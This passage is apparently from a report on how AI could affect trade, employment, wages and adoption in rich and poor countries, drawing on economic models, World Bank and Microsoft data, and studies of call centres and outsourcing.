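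Alonso and colleagues extend their model to include this effect. They divide workers into skilled and unskilled, with 30 percent skilled in the rich region and 2 percent in the poor one, and let robots replace only the unskilled. They also add a second good, so that one relies more on skilled work and the other on unskilled work. The poor region makes only the unskilled-intensive good. Better robots make that good cheaper to produce, so its price falls. When σ is high, the loss from the lower price outweighs the small benefit the poor region gets from using robots itself, and the poor region's output falls permanently. The rich region makes more of the unskilled-intensive good.

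Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, fear that such forces could reverse the gains that poorer countries have made from world trade over the past half century. Their summary for the Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET), *Artificial Intelligence Could Mean Large Increases in Prosperity*, describes two dangers besides the loss of cheap labour as an advantage. AI may let the world produce more with fewer natural resources, which would hurt countries that depend on exporting them. It also tends to favour a few dominant firms, mostly in rich countries, because a company can copy software for every customer in the world.

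Korinek and Stiglitz contrast AI with the Industrial Revolution. Mechanised spinning raised a worker's output of cotton about 500-fold and required less skill, so it eventually increased the demand for ordinary workers. AI could reduce that demand. When a whole country loses through trade, its government has no winners at home to tax in order to compensate the losers. They therefore propose international measures, such as letting developing countries use patented technology free or cheaply. They argue that this would cost inventors little, because most patent income comes from rich countries.

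The danger to exporters of raw materials seems the weakest part of the argument. In other work, Korinek expects raw materials to stay scarce while machines become abundant, which would make the materials more valuable. AI could reduce the amount of a metal each machine needs and still raise total demand for it. If AI halves the copper in a robot but the world builds five times as many robots, robot makers need 2.5 times as much copper. Zambia, which exports copper, could then gain while Bangladesh lost. The money would reach ordinary Zambians only through taxes, royalties or mining jobs, and machines may take many of the mining jobs.

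### If AI replaces skilled workers instead

The fall in the price of poor countries' exports depends on robots replacing unskilled workers. Alonso and colleagues note that the effect reverses if robots replace skilled workers instead. There is good reason to expect AI to replace skilled workers at first, because it already writes software and legal documents but can't yet pick coffee.

The reversal follows from the Heckscher-Ohlin theory of trade, in which countries export goods that rely on whatever they have in abundance. Ethiopia has many workers with little schooling and exports coffee, while Switzerland has many scientists and exports medicines. In the theory's strongest form, trade also equalises the pay of similar workers everywhere, because they make goods that sell at the same world price. A country is then rich only because more of its workers are skilled.

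In a simple example of such a world, a rich country has 100 people, 60 of them skilled, and a poor country has 400 people, 40 of them skilled. Half of world income goes to skilled work and half to unskilled work, so a skilled worker earns $40,000 and an unskilled worker earns $10,000. Adding 300 AI workers, each able to do the job of one skilled person, makes skilled work as plentiful as unskilled work. World output doubles, and everyone earns a wage of $20,000.

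| | Average in the rich country | Average in the poor country | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income before AI | $28,000 | $13,000 | 2.2-fold |
| Wage with AI | $20,000 | $20,000 | None |
| Income if the rich country owns all the AI | $80,000 | $20,000 | 4-fold |
| Income if the poor country owns 40 percent of it | $56,000 | $26,000 | 2.2-fold |

Wages converge completely, partly because skilled workers everywhere lose half their pay. But the income gap between the countries nearly doubles if people in the rich country own all the AI. To keep the gap where it was, the poor country would have to own 40 percent of it, far more than poor countries own today. People in the poor country are better off than before in every case. Competition among AI companies would help them further if it pushed the price of AI work down towards the cost of running it, because most of the gain would then go to customers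 instead of owners.

The example rests on strong assumptions. Trade has not equalised wages for similar workers. A cleaner in Seattle earns many times what a cleaner in Lilongwe does. Skill explains only part of the difference in income. Even after Alonso and colleagues allow for education, their poor region produces only 38 percent as much as the rich one from the same inputs. The theory also assumes that AI replaces skilled workers. If AI makes them more productive and firms still need them, their pay could rise, which could benefit rich countries more because they have more skilled workers.

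How much people in poor countries would gain also depends on what they buy. Proenca points out that most people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo farm, and that the country lacks roads, trucks and houses more than it lacks lawyers. Cheaper legal work would help such a country very little, but cheaper engineering would help more if it lowered the price of imported trucks.

The two results may apply one after the other. While AI mainly does desk work, shirts and coffee could become more valuable relative to software. Once robots can sew shirts and pick coffee, the prices of these goods could fall again. A country that took the first period as proof that it was safe might invest in garment factories shortly before robots could do the sewing.

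### Paying for AI from abroad

Firms in poor countries can also buy foreign AI for their own office work, and the payments leave the country. In *Burning the Bridge* (Levy Yeyati, 2026), an accounting firm serves more clients by handing the routine work to a foreign AI agent. Its clients are still local, but part of what they pay now goes abroad. The country has to earn that money through exports. If it has no foreign loans to draw on, its total income E is:

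E = (1 − μ_T) × Y_T / (γ_T + γ_N × μ_N)

Y_T is the country's output of tradable goods and services, and γ_T is the share of spending on them. γ_N is the share of spending on local services that can use AI. μ_T and μ_N are the shares of revenue that the two sectors pay to foreign AI suppliers. Suppose tradable output is 30, people spend 30 percent of their income on tradables and 40 percent on these local services, and nobody uses foreign AI. Income is then 30 / 0.3, or 100. If the local services start paying 10 percent of their revenue to foreign AI suppliers, income falls to 30 / 0.34, or about 88.

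The loss occurs when wages are already as low as workers will accept, so people who lose office work end up working fewer hours. If wages could still fall, these workers could move to other jobs, and the result might differ. People might also consume more despite earning less, because AI makes the services cheaper.

The effect on the country then depends largely on the price of the AI. If a person does a task for $10 and the AI costs its supplier $2, the supplier and the buyer divide a saving of $8. A supplier that takes 15 percent of the saving charges $3.20. Using Brazilian data, Levy Yeyati finds that once suppliers take more than about 15 percent, further use of AI in local services reduces the country's output net of payments for foreign AI, however cheap the AI is to run. Among exporters the threshold is about 66 percent, because AI can help them sell more and earn the dollars to pay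 for it.

These thresholds are more a warning about monopoly than a forecast. Levy Yeyati has no data on what share suppliers capture, and the rapid fall in AI prices suggests that competition is strong now, though it could weaken later. A firm that has dismissed its accountants can't easily rehire them, and a supplier that knows this can charge more when the contract is renewed.

### Money from relatives abroad

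Some countries depend more on their emigrants' earnings than on their exports. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, 2026) scores 141 countries on how much of their people's work AI could do. Tajikistan scores below average when only jobs within the country are counted. But remittances (money that migrants send home) from Russia alone equal 37 percent of its national income, and Russian jobs are much more exposed to AI. Counting these payments raises Tajikistan's score above average.

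If AI cut the money migrants send home by a fifth, Tajik families would lose income worth about 7 percent of Tajikistan's economy. Whether that happens depends on which jobs the migrants have. Russia's overall exposure to AI includes the jobs of clerks and programmers, but a Tajik bricklayer in Moscow could be safe from AI that works only on a computer. The bricklayer might even earn more if Russians became richer and built more houses. The payments would be at risk if robots could lay bricks, or if the Russian government responded to unemployment by closing the border to migrants.

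### Cheap knowledge and new products

Poor countries stand to gain most clearly from things that AI makes cheap or possible for the first time. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) argues for "small AI", low-cost tools that work through text messages, voice calls and basic phones. These tools can help with medical screening and give farmers better weather forecasts, even where electricity and internet access are poor. Kenya has two doctors for every 10,000 people, compared with 37 in the United States, so AI medical advice that adds little for an American patient could be the only advice a Kenyan patient gets.

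But advice can't supply what a clinic or a farm is missing. *The intelligence is plenty but the workers are few* observes that even millions of data scientists would probably do little for small farms, because other things hold farming back. A farmer who learns which fertiliser to use still needs the money to buy it. Chaar, Filippucci and colleagues, in *AI and the global productivity divide*, also expect poorer countries to gain less productivity from AI, because most of the gains occur in knowledge-intensive services and these countries have few of them.

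New products may matter more than advice, and Tadepalli expects them to account for most of AI's long-run effect. Companies now design seeds mainly for American crops and conditions, because research on the crops of poor countries is rarely profitable. If AI makes it much cheaper to breed and test new varieties, that research could become worthwhile, and farmers could plant the new seeds without a computer, a robot or any knowledge of AI. Better seeds would address a direct cause of poverty. Rethink Priorities' *What do increasing AI capabilities mean for global health and development* lists poor soils, heat and disease among the burdens that economists blame for low incomes in the tropics.

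Such gains could easily outweigh the losses from trade for a family that grows its own food, but they would be less help to a city that depends on garment exports.

### Buying the machines

Proenca thinks the losses could combine into a poverty trap. Weaker exports bring in fewer dollars, and higher interest rates make them harder to borrow, so firms buy fewer machines. They then produce less and have less to invest the following year. People would still get better medicines and free AI on their phones, but most would stay in badly paid jobs with little equipment. Proenca describes this as close to the worst case and uses it to find policies that would work even then.

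Proenca's remedy is for poor countries to acquire AI-run machines themselves. Governments should find out what stops their own firms from investing in these machines and remove it. Once firms invest, higher output raises incomes, which pay for further investment. Proenca rejects relying on a national fund that buys shares in AI companies, or on remittances from workers sent abroad.

Tadepalli considers this the most optimistic strategy available, because a country can import self-driving tractors, crop-spraying drones and warehouse robots right away, while educating its workforce takes decades. The difficulty is paying for the machines. A $10,000 drone on a five-year loan costs about $2,300 a year at 5 percent interest and $3,300 at 20 percent. If it adds $3,000 a year to the harvest, it is a good investment only at the lower rate. An AI boom that makes the drone more useful could also raise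 the interest rate on the loan.

Local wages also limit the strategy. Subsidising robots that cost more than the workers they replace would only move the loss to the government. The machines worth buying early are those that do something cheap labour can't, such as spraying a field before a pest spreads. It may be better to delay buying other robots, since prices are falling by about a quarter a year.

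Governments could raise the money at home. Tadepalli notes that East Asian governments did so by holding interest rates down, so that households in effect lent cheaply to industry. This is harder when savers can earn far more by investing in AI abroad, and a government would probably have to stop them from moving their money. Households would then lose the foreign returns that made poor-country savers better off in the model by Alonso and colleagues, a sacrifice that makes sense only if the machines earn more at home.

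Borrowing abroad avoids that conflict, but the loan may have to be repaid in dollars. If the loan pays for a tractor used to grow maize for Malawians, the maize is sold for kwacha. The debt is easier to repay if the maize replaces imported food, because Malawi then needs fewer dollars for imports. If it doesn't, Malawi has to earn the dollars through exports, which AI may be making harder to sell.

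## How AI has spread among countries so far

Generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, has reached poorer countries much sooner than earlier technologies did. The World Bank estimates that high-income countries began using the steam engine about 80 years before lower-income countries adopted it widely. The lag was about 40 years for electricity and about 20 for computers and the internet. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, more than 70 percent of its traffic came from the United States, but within six months middle-income countries accounted for half.

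The economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri traced 25 technologies across 139 countries and found that the lags before a technology arrives have shortened, but the gaps in how intensively countries use it have widened. For example, a country whose ministries own a few hundred computers has adopted the computer, but it will gain little until shops and factories have them too. Latham-Proença assumed a ten-year lag in the productive use of AI, so the quick arrival of chatbots doesn't refute that assumption.

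### How many people use AI

Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) estimates that 27.5 percent of people aged 15 to 64 in the Global North used a generative AI product in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 15.4 percent in the Global South. An earlier Microsoft report (2026) gives estimates for both halves of 2025.

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
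|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9 percent | 13.1 percent | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7 percent | 14.1 percent | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5 percent | 15.4 percent | 12.1 | 1.79 |

The gap in AI use between the North and the South has widened in percentage points, but the ratio has hardly changed, because use in the South is growing at almost the same percentage rate as in the North. If the ratio stays the same, the gap in percentage points will keep growing until use in the North approaches its ceiling.

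Countries can use AI heavily without building it. Campus Technology's *Global AI Use Rises as Adoption Gap Continues to Widen* (2026) reports from the same data that the United Arab Emirates leads in AI use at 70.1 percent, while the United States ranks 21st at 31.3 percent.

Microsoft can't observe most of this use directly. According to *Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025), the company starts with the share of its own users who engage with AI, then adjusts for how many people have desktop computers and how much people in each country use phones instead. Malay Mail (2026) notes that the data come mainly from Windows computers and Microsoft products, cover Apple devices only partly, and have gaps for some countries, including Russia. Where most people go online by phone, the estimate depends heavily on the phone adjustment, so it is probably least reliable in the poorest countries. The measure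 also makes no distinction between someone who asks a chatbot one question in three months and a programmer who uses one all day.

The gap looks far wider when low-income countries are counted separately. Using website traffic for April 2025, the World Bank estimates that nearly 25 percent of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT. In low-income countries the share was only 0.7 percent. Middle-income countries were in between, at 5.8 percent for the richer half of the group and 4.7 percent for the poorer half. The Center for Global Development's *Three Reasons Why AI May Widen Global Inequality* puts internet access at 93 percent in high-income countries and 27 percent in low-income ones. By these figures, nearly one person in four used ChatGPT in high-income countries, compared with roughly one in 500 in low-income countries. The true difference is probably somewhat smaller,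 because the traffic data can count a person with a phone and a laptop twice, and owning both is more common in rich countries.

The AI company Anthropic measures how much people in each country use its Claude models. Its index divides a country's share of all Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, so a score of 1 means average use per working-age person. In September 2025, Anthropic reported scores of 4.6 for Singapore, 0.36 for Indonesia, 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria. The sample was a million conversations from that August, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Study Tracks AI Adoption Across Countries, Industries* (2025). By November, India was among the five countries with the highest total use, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Ranks Among Top Claude Users But Anthropic Flags Widening AI Divide*. India's total is high despite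 low use per person because its population is so large.

Anthropic also found that a country with 1 percent more income per person has on average 0.7 percent more Claude use per person. At that rate, a country ten times richer has about five times the use. But Strauss (2026), in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, reanalysed Anthropic's data and found that income does not explain the differences among middle-income countries, where much of the world's population lives. The overall pattern may be due in large part to the gap between very rich countries and everyone else, so forecasters can't assume that AI use will rise as a middle-income country gets richer.

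Within poorer countries, a small group does most of the productive work with AI. *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026), an IMF working paper, uses five rounds of Anthropic's data from January 2025 to February 2026 to measure how concentrated the value of AI use is among occupations. Developing economies score close to 1 on its index, which means a few professional occupations generate virtually all of that value. High-income economies average 0.4 to 0.5, and in many countries the score is falling. Use broadens more slowly in countries where English is not an official language. Because both this index and the country scores come from one company's product, a country where people prefer a rival's chatbot could look less advanced than it is.

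### Having a chatbot and using AI in production

The World Bank's 2026 survey of firms distinguishes using chatbots from using AI agents or AI that automates a process. A shopkeeper who asks a chatbot to translate a letter has adopted AI in a much weaker sense than a bank whose software processes loan applications unaided. The survey covers 3,813 formal firms with at least five workers in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand, and 392 in the United States. The table gives the share of firms reporting each kind of use.

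| Size of firm | Chatbots, United States | Chatbots, six developing countries | Agents or automation, United States | Agents or automation, six developing countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All firms | 34 percent | 20 percent | 24 percent | 10 percent |
| 5 to 19 workers | 24 percent | 17 percent | 14 percent | 8 percent |
| 20 or more workers | 51 percent | 27 percent | 42 percent | 14 percent |

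Small firms in the six countries are not far behind small American firms in using chatbots. Among larger firms, American ones are three times as likely to use agents or automation as those in the six countries. This gap is more worrying because larger firms are most able to export and to reorganise their work around a new technology.

In Nigeria, 21 percent of firms that keep their records mainly by hand already use AI in some form, mostly chatbots on a phone. Such a firm can use a chatbot to draft advertisements, but an agent can't manage its stock if the stock records are only on paper.

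AI advice also helps some firms more than others. In Kenya, researchers gave small business owners an AI mentor on WhatsApp. Businesses that were already doing well improved, while weaker ones did worse than before. Owners of the stronger businesses questioned the chatbot until it gave advice that suited their business. Owners of the weaker ones tended to follow generic advice even when it didn't fit.

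The survey probably understates the gap between whole economies. In low-income and lower-middle-income countries, almost 90 percent of workers work in businesses with fewer than ten people, and more than half are self-employed. Most of these businesses are too small for the survey, and none of the six countries is in the World Bank's low-income group.

### Which jobs today's AI could affect

Economists call a job exposed to AI if AI could do or assist with many of its tasks. Researchers measure exposure by listing the tasks in each occupation and having experts or AI models judge which ones AI can handle. They then count how many people in each country work in each occupation. The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) reports the following results.

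| Effect of generative AI | Low- and middle-income countries | High-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Could automate the job | 4.5 percent of jobs | 14.2 percent of jobs |
| Could make the worker more productive | 16.2 percent of jobs | 18.7 percent of jobs |

In developing countries, AI could improve between three and four jobs for every job it puts at risk, compared with little more than one in high-income countries. This is a large part of the World Bank's case for optimism.

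However, job losses from AI may come before the benefits. Dawn describes a study by the World Bank and the International Labour Organization, which found that workers in jobs open to automation are often already online, so AI can affect their work quickly. It also found that workers whom AI could help often lack a reliable connection. An accounts clerk in Lahore might lose a job to AI years before a village nurse could get help from it.

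Exposure explains little of the gap in use. Internet users in high-income countries are about 36 times as likely to use ChatGPT as those in low-income countries, but exposure is only about three times as high. The exposure measures also assume that each occupation involves the same or nearly the same tasks everywhere, and they leave out jobs that AI might create.

So far, AI's effects on hiring have also been smaller in poorer countries. The World Bank reports an analysis of online job adverts in 84 economies between 2021 and 2025. In high-income countries, adverts for jobs that AI can easily do fell markedly after the release of ChatGPT. In other countries, the fall was much smaller and could have been due to chance. Many jobs in poor countries are never advertised online, so the result applies mainly to formal office work.

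### Call centres and software services

Office work done for foreign clients is the first serious test of whether low wages protect workers from AI, because a client can replace these workers with AI without installing anything in their country. The evidence so far is mixed.

Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts worldwide call centre employment 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. The last eight quarters are the only ones since 2009 in which employment was lower than a year earlier. The decline began in high-income countries. In middle-income countries, call centre employment grew in step with other office work until ChatGPT appeared, and has since stalled or shrunk while other office work kept growing. A general economic slowdown is therefore an unlikely cause, but changes specific to call centres other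 than AI could still have contributed.

Employment in contact centres and related business services in the Philippines is still rising. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports industry figures showing that the sector added about 60,000 workers in 2025, bringing the total to 1.68 million.

Both can be true. If the world had 10 million call-centre workers at the peak, a fall of 5.3 percent would be a net loss of 530,000 jobs. The Philippines could still add 60,000 if other countries lost 590,000. The two sources also cover different periods, and the Philippine figure includes business services other than call centres.

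The Philippines may even be gaining work because clients elsewhere are cutting costs. In the task model, a machine that is slightly cheaper than an American agent replaces the American first, and clients may send Manila the calls that the machine can't handle. AI can also make foreign workers more useful. Fortune (2026) cites research in which automatic translation of eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5 percent, and the economist Emma Harrington suggests that AI may now be doing the same for labour.

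Higher productivity could still reduce employment. In one study, AI assistance let customer-support workers resolve 15 percent more problems an hour. An employer could then handle the same number of calls with 13 percent fewer people, or keep everyone if lower prices brought in 15 percent more calls. Philippine industry leaders originally aimed for 2.5 million workers by 2028 across the wider outsourcing industry, which employed about 1.9 million in 2025. Their best case is now 2.14 million. Reaching it would require growth of about 4 percent a year, close to the 2025 rate, so The Straits Times sees the change partly as a correction of an unrealistic target.

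The cause of Jamaica's decline in outsourcing jobs is hard to identify. The Jamaica Gleaner's *20,000 outsourcing jobs lost, but AI not to blame, say experts* (2026) reports that outsourcing employment there fell from 60,000 to 40,000 in two years. Industry leaders blame low productivity, a hurricane, a shortage of workers, and the loss of clients to countries with better incentives. Some of the jobs may therefore have gone to places like the Philippines. But the industry's earnings fell by only about 10 percent, to $900 million in 2025, so earnings per worker must have risen. Perhaps the lowest-paid work left the country, or AI was doing more of the work than industry leaders acknowledge.

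Software and office services make up much of India's exports. The World Bank reports that generative AI reduced Indian job adverts for office occupations that AI can easily take over, with the largest effects on entry-level workers. Across South Asia, adverts for the office occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 20 percent. They fell more at multinationals' local branches than at firms with no foreign customers, as one would expect if companies were automating tasks instead of buying them from abroad.

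An IT company can post far fewer job adverts and still employ the same number of people for some time, because adverts measure only new hiring. Graduates looking for their first job suffer before anyone else. India also has more adverts for jobs requiring AI skills than most middle-income countries, relative to the size of its workforce. These jobs are mainly for experienced developers and analysts, so they are little help to graduates who can't find an employer to train them.

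Studies disagree about how AI affects offshoring as a whole. On one large freelance platform, jobs outsourced to developing countries fell 39 percent in 2025. Other studies that the World Bank cites find that AI increases offshoring or has no measurable effect. Freelancers are the easiest workers to stop hiring, so the fall may be an early sign of what will happen to larger suppliers, or freelance work may simply be the most exposed part of the market.

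### Will AI repeat the success of the mobile phone?

The World Bank thinks AI could let developing countries do "in a decade what might otherwise take a century". Apart from the exposure figures, its evidence comes mainly from trials of particular tools. In Ghana, pupils who used a mathematics tutor by text message for two half-hour sessions a week over eight months gained nearly a year of extra learning, at about $5 per pupil. In a trial across 40 Kenyan health facilities, mothers with access to a chatbot learned more about their health and sought care more often. These results are good reasons to use the tools, but they don't show that whole economies will catch up.

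The World Bank's growth estimates suggest that AI would slow poorer countries' catch-up. In the most optimistic scenario it reports, AI raises the growth that advanced economies can sustain in the 2020s from 1.2 to 3.6 percent a year, and that of developing economies from 4.1 to 4.9 percent. Developing economies would still grow faster than advanced ones, but by 1.3 percentage points instead of 2.9. The estimates assume current rates of adoption, and the World Bank attributes about two-thirds of the difference in productivity gains to adoption, so poorer countries could do better by using AI more.

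The Center for Global Development's post on inequality, produced by a UN Development Programme project, argues that poor countries have caught up somewhat since 2000 and that AI could slow or reverse this. It reasons that rich countries are better equipped to use AI and better able to support workers who lose their jobs. Its data mostly measure readiness. For example, fixed broadband costs 1 percent of average monthly income in high-income countries and 31 percent in low-income ones. Such figures make slow adoption plausible, but they don't measure AI's effect on incomes. The post also says that automation could eliminate 60 percent of Bangladesh's garment jobs by 2030, much sooner than the 15 years in the AI Frontiers account, which suggests that the figure is closer to a guess than a forecast.

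Deena Mousa makes a more detailed case for pessimism in Under Development by comparing AI with the mobile phone. In much of sub-Saharan Africa, fewer than one adult in 50 had a landline, yet about half had mobile phones within two decades. Kenya's mobile-money system, M-Pesa, lifted an estimated 194,000 households out of poverty. Phones succeeded because poor countries could adopt them without first building a landline network, and M-Pesa solved a problem that was holding people back. Mousa argues that AI needs things these countries lack, such as reliable power and digital records, and often solves problems that are not the main obstacle. AI may detect a tumour early, for example, but that saves few lives where patients can't get chemotherapy.

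Mousa draws on infrastructure data and on tests of AI in unfamiliar settings. About 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity. Mobile broadband doesn't reach 13 percent of the region's people, and another 60 percent have coverage but don't use it. A basic internet device costs the poorest fifth about 99 percent of a month's income. In a South African study, a tuberculosis model that had passed tests elsewhere flagged only about a quarter of the abnormal X-rays. The World Bank describes a tool, built in India with the government's tuberculosis division, that analyses the sound of coughs and flags nine in ten cases, according to its developer. The two tools do different jobs, but the difference in their results supports the World Bank's advice to adapt AI locally as much as it supports Mousa's doubts.

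Mousa also argues that poor countries can't have a boom without disruption, because AI raises productivity by taking over work and they have little office work to take over. This goes too far, since M-Pesa helped Kenyans without automating many of their jobs, and a cheap AI tutor could do the same where there are too few teachers. Mousa's point about missing inputs is stronger, and the survey of firms supports it. Chatbots, which need only a phone, have spread much more evenly than AI that has to work with a firm's records and equipment.

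### From chatbots to AGI

AGI could by definition do every task, so every job in every country would be exposed, and the difference between 4.5 and 14.2 percent would disappear. The World Bank models a less extreme scenario, in which AI spreads to manual work and three-quarters of occupations become exposed by 2035. More than half of employment in low- and middle-income countries would then be exposed, compared with 25 percent if AI improves moderately. Whether employers replaced those workers would depend on the cost of machines, which exposure measures don't include.

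Some obstacles to adoption also exist because current AI is weak. The struggling Kenyan shopkeepers had to know which advice to ignore. A more capable system could study the business and give better advice, or digitise the paper ledger from photographs. AGI may therefore become useful to such firms sooner than the current gap in use suggests, though it would still need electricity and a connection. None of the figures on use measures the spread of robots that could do a labourer's job, so they are almost no help in predicting how quickly AGI would reach farming or construction.

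The call-centre figures could mislead in the opposite direction. While AI assists people or leaves them the harder calls, a low-wage worker in Manila can be the best person to employ, and the industry can grow. That advantage disappears once AI handles every call well, so employment in the Philippines could keep rising until shortly before it falls. Calls per worker would give an earlier warning than employment, because they would start to rise while the industry was still hiring.

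## What happens to wages when machines can do all work

Wages across a whole economy could follow the same path as employment in Manila's call centres, rising for years while machines take over more of the work, then collapsing before machines have taken all of it. This happens in Korinek and Suh's 2024 model, the source of the 18 percent growth rate that Latham-Proença used. In other models of full automation, wages level off or keep rising. In nearly all of the models, labour's share of income shrinks towards zero, so the dispute is over how much a tiny share of a very large economy would be worth.

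### Rising wages, then a collapse

In Korinek and Suh's model, machines take over tasks in order of complexity, and the tasks are complements: a hospital can't replace missing surgeons with extra bookkeeping. While labour is scarce, output is:

Y = A × [K^((σ−1)/σ) × Φ^(1/σ) + L^((σ−1)/σ) × (1 − Φ)^(1/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is all capital, including robots and compute, L is labour and A is productivity. Φ (phi) is the automation share. Here σ measures how easily one task can stand in for another, which is different from its meaning in the model by Alonso and colleagues. Korinek and Suh set it at 0.5 in their simulations, and the formulas for output and the wage, w, then become much simpler:

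Y = A / (Φ² / K + (1 − Φ)² / L)

w = (Y² / A) × ((1 − Φ) / L)²

Labour stays scarce, and a worker earns more than a unit of capital, as long as the automation share is below this threshold:

Φ = K / (K + L)

With ten units of capital per worker, the threshold is reached when machines can do 10/11 of tasks, or about 91 percent. Beyond it, so few tasks are left for humans alone that some people work on tasks machines can also do. A worker then earns as much as the unit of capital that could do the same work.

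The table applies these formulas to an illustrative economy with ten units of capital per worker. Output and the wage both start at 1.

| Share of tasks automated | Output per worker | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100 percent |
| 50 percent | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91 percent |
| 70 percent | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65 percent |
| 80 percent | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38 percent |
| 90 percent | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11 percent |
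| 91 percent or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9 percent |

The wage peaks when machines do about 70 percent of tasks because automation has two opposite effects. It applies plentiful capital to more tasks, which raises output and makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. It also crowds workers into fewer tasks, which makes each worker's labour less valuable. The first effect is stronger initially, but the second eventually outweighs it.

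Wages can fall very suddenly. When Korinek and Suh set σ at 0.2, which makes tasks even harder to substitute for one another, wages rise until machines do about 83 percent of tasks, then drop by about 85 percent before that share reaches 91 percent. A government that tracked only wages would have no warning before the drop began.

History so far looks like the half of the table where wages rise. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) notes that farming employed 80 to 90 percent of American workers in the 18th century and employs less than 2 percent today, while real income per worker has risen about 25-fold. Machines made food cheap, and people spent the savings on things that still needed workers. By this argument, workers are better off if AI is far better than people at the work it takes over, because a machine that is only slightly better replaces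 workers without lowering prices much.

*Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) estimates that further automation would still raise wages in the United States and 11 other industrialised countries. It attributes 16 percent of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019 to the fall in the labour share. The estimate is good evidence about the effect of somewhat more automation than today, but it does not rule out a later fall in wages, because wages in the table are also still rising at 50 percent automation, shortly before they peak.

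Tabarrok points out in *AGI will not make labor worthless* that workers have received 50 to 60 percent of income for at least 200 years, although machines now do almost everything that people did in 1800. But the labour share also stays nearly constant in Korinek and Suh's slowest scenario, so the historical record fits their model too and can't rule out a later collapse.

The labour share can start to fall well before wages do. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds that each has its own threshold for σ, Alonso and colleagues' measure of how easily firms can replace people with AI. The labour share falls once σ exceeds 1. If ordinary capital receives 35 percent of income, the wage falls only once σ exceeds about 2.9. Most of the estimates in the earlier discussion of trade were between 1 and 3.3, so robots and AI have probably been reducing the labour share without yet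 reducing the average wage.

### The race between automation and investment

The more capital there is, the more tasks machines can do before labour stops being scarce. With 100 units of capital per worker instead of ten, they could do 99 percent of tasks before that happened. Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps up with automation.

Korinek and Suh start their simulations with 61 percent of tasks automated and workers receiving 66 percent of income. If human work has a maximum complexity and machines reach it in 20 years, wages grow slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up. If machines reach it in five years, wages collapse after about three. The wage falls by almost two-thirds, from 1.40 at the start to 0.50.

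The size of that fall is much less certain than the fall in the labour share. Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, objects that anyone who models machines becoming perfect substitutes for people must also choose what else in the formula to hold fixed. Different choices give very different final wages, and Trammell sees no particular reason to prefer Korinek and Suh's choice.

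In the case where human work has no maximum complexity, Korinek and Suh assume that the share of tasks left to people shrinks by a constant percentage each year, so it never reaches zero. The table shows the long-run results, using their values for the other quantities.

| Yearly fall in the share of tasks left to people | Long-run wage growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1 percent | 2 percent |
| 5 percent | 10 percent |
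| 9 percent | 18 percent |
| 12 percent | 12 percent |
| 15 percent | 6 percent |
| More than 18 percent | None, after a collapse |

The first row is Korinek and Suh's "business as usual" scenario. At automation rates up to 9 percent a year, faster automation makes wages grow faster, because investment supplies enough capital for the newly automated tasks. Above 9 percent, investment falls behind. Above 18 percent, labour stops being scarce, even though people still have tasks that no machine can do.

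Wages can also collapse and then recover. In another scenario, machines take over a large share of tasks within a few years, but people keep doing a small share for legal or cultural reasons. Wages fall almost as fast as in the five-year scenario, then start growing again around the ninth year, once the economy has built enough capital to make labour scarce. Those nine years would be ruinous for a worker without savings, even if wages were high on average over the long run.

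A government could in principle avoid the collapse by slowing automation. In the 20-year scenario, the policy that maximises wage growth leaves automation alone for about 14 years and then slows it. Wages keep growing exponentially, but the economy eventually forgoes almost all the output it could have produced. A country that chose this policy would also have to compete with countries that didn't.

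### Where the 18 percent comes from

Under full automation, growth depends on how quickly machines multiply. Korinek and Suh assume that each dollar of capital produces 50 cents of output a year, and they calculate growth as follows:

growth = (A − ρ − δ) / η = (0.50 − 0.04 − 0.10) / 2 = 0.18

A is the output from a unit of capital, ρ (rho) is the rate at which people discount the future, δ (delta) is the share of capital that wears out each year, and η (eta) measures how reluctant people are to give up consumption now in order to have more later. With these values, people invest 56 percent of output. Each dollar of capital produces 50 cents of output, of which 28 cents are spent on new machines. Ten of those cents replace worn-out machines, and the other 18 add to the capital stock.

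If people invested 30 percent of output instead, the same machines would give growth of only 5 percent a year. If they saved at the rate given by the formula but each dollar of capital produced 30 cents, growth would be 8 percent. Korinek and Suh took their values from standard economic models, and no one has measured them in an economy run by robots. The 18 percent is therefore an example of what full automation could do, and Latham-Proença's estimates of the cost of a ten-year lag are only as reliable as this rate. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up research, which could make growth faster and eventually restore wage growth.

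### What work is worth once compute can do it

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) examines where wages end up in the long run. He defines AGI as knowing how to turn compute into any kind of useful work, and counts the energy and machinery needed for physical work as part of the compute. He divides work into two kinds, bottleneck and supplementary. Growth can't continue without bottleneck work, such as producing energy and food. Supplementary work, possibly including hospitality and the arts, can stay at a fixed amount while the rest of the economy grows.

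As compute keeps growing, the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work. If it left some to people, a fixed number of workers would have to support ever more production elsewhere. It may leave some supplementary work to people, but only where they cost less than the compute that would replace them. If people and AI compete in every kind of work, output is:

Y = A × (Q + H)

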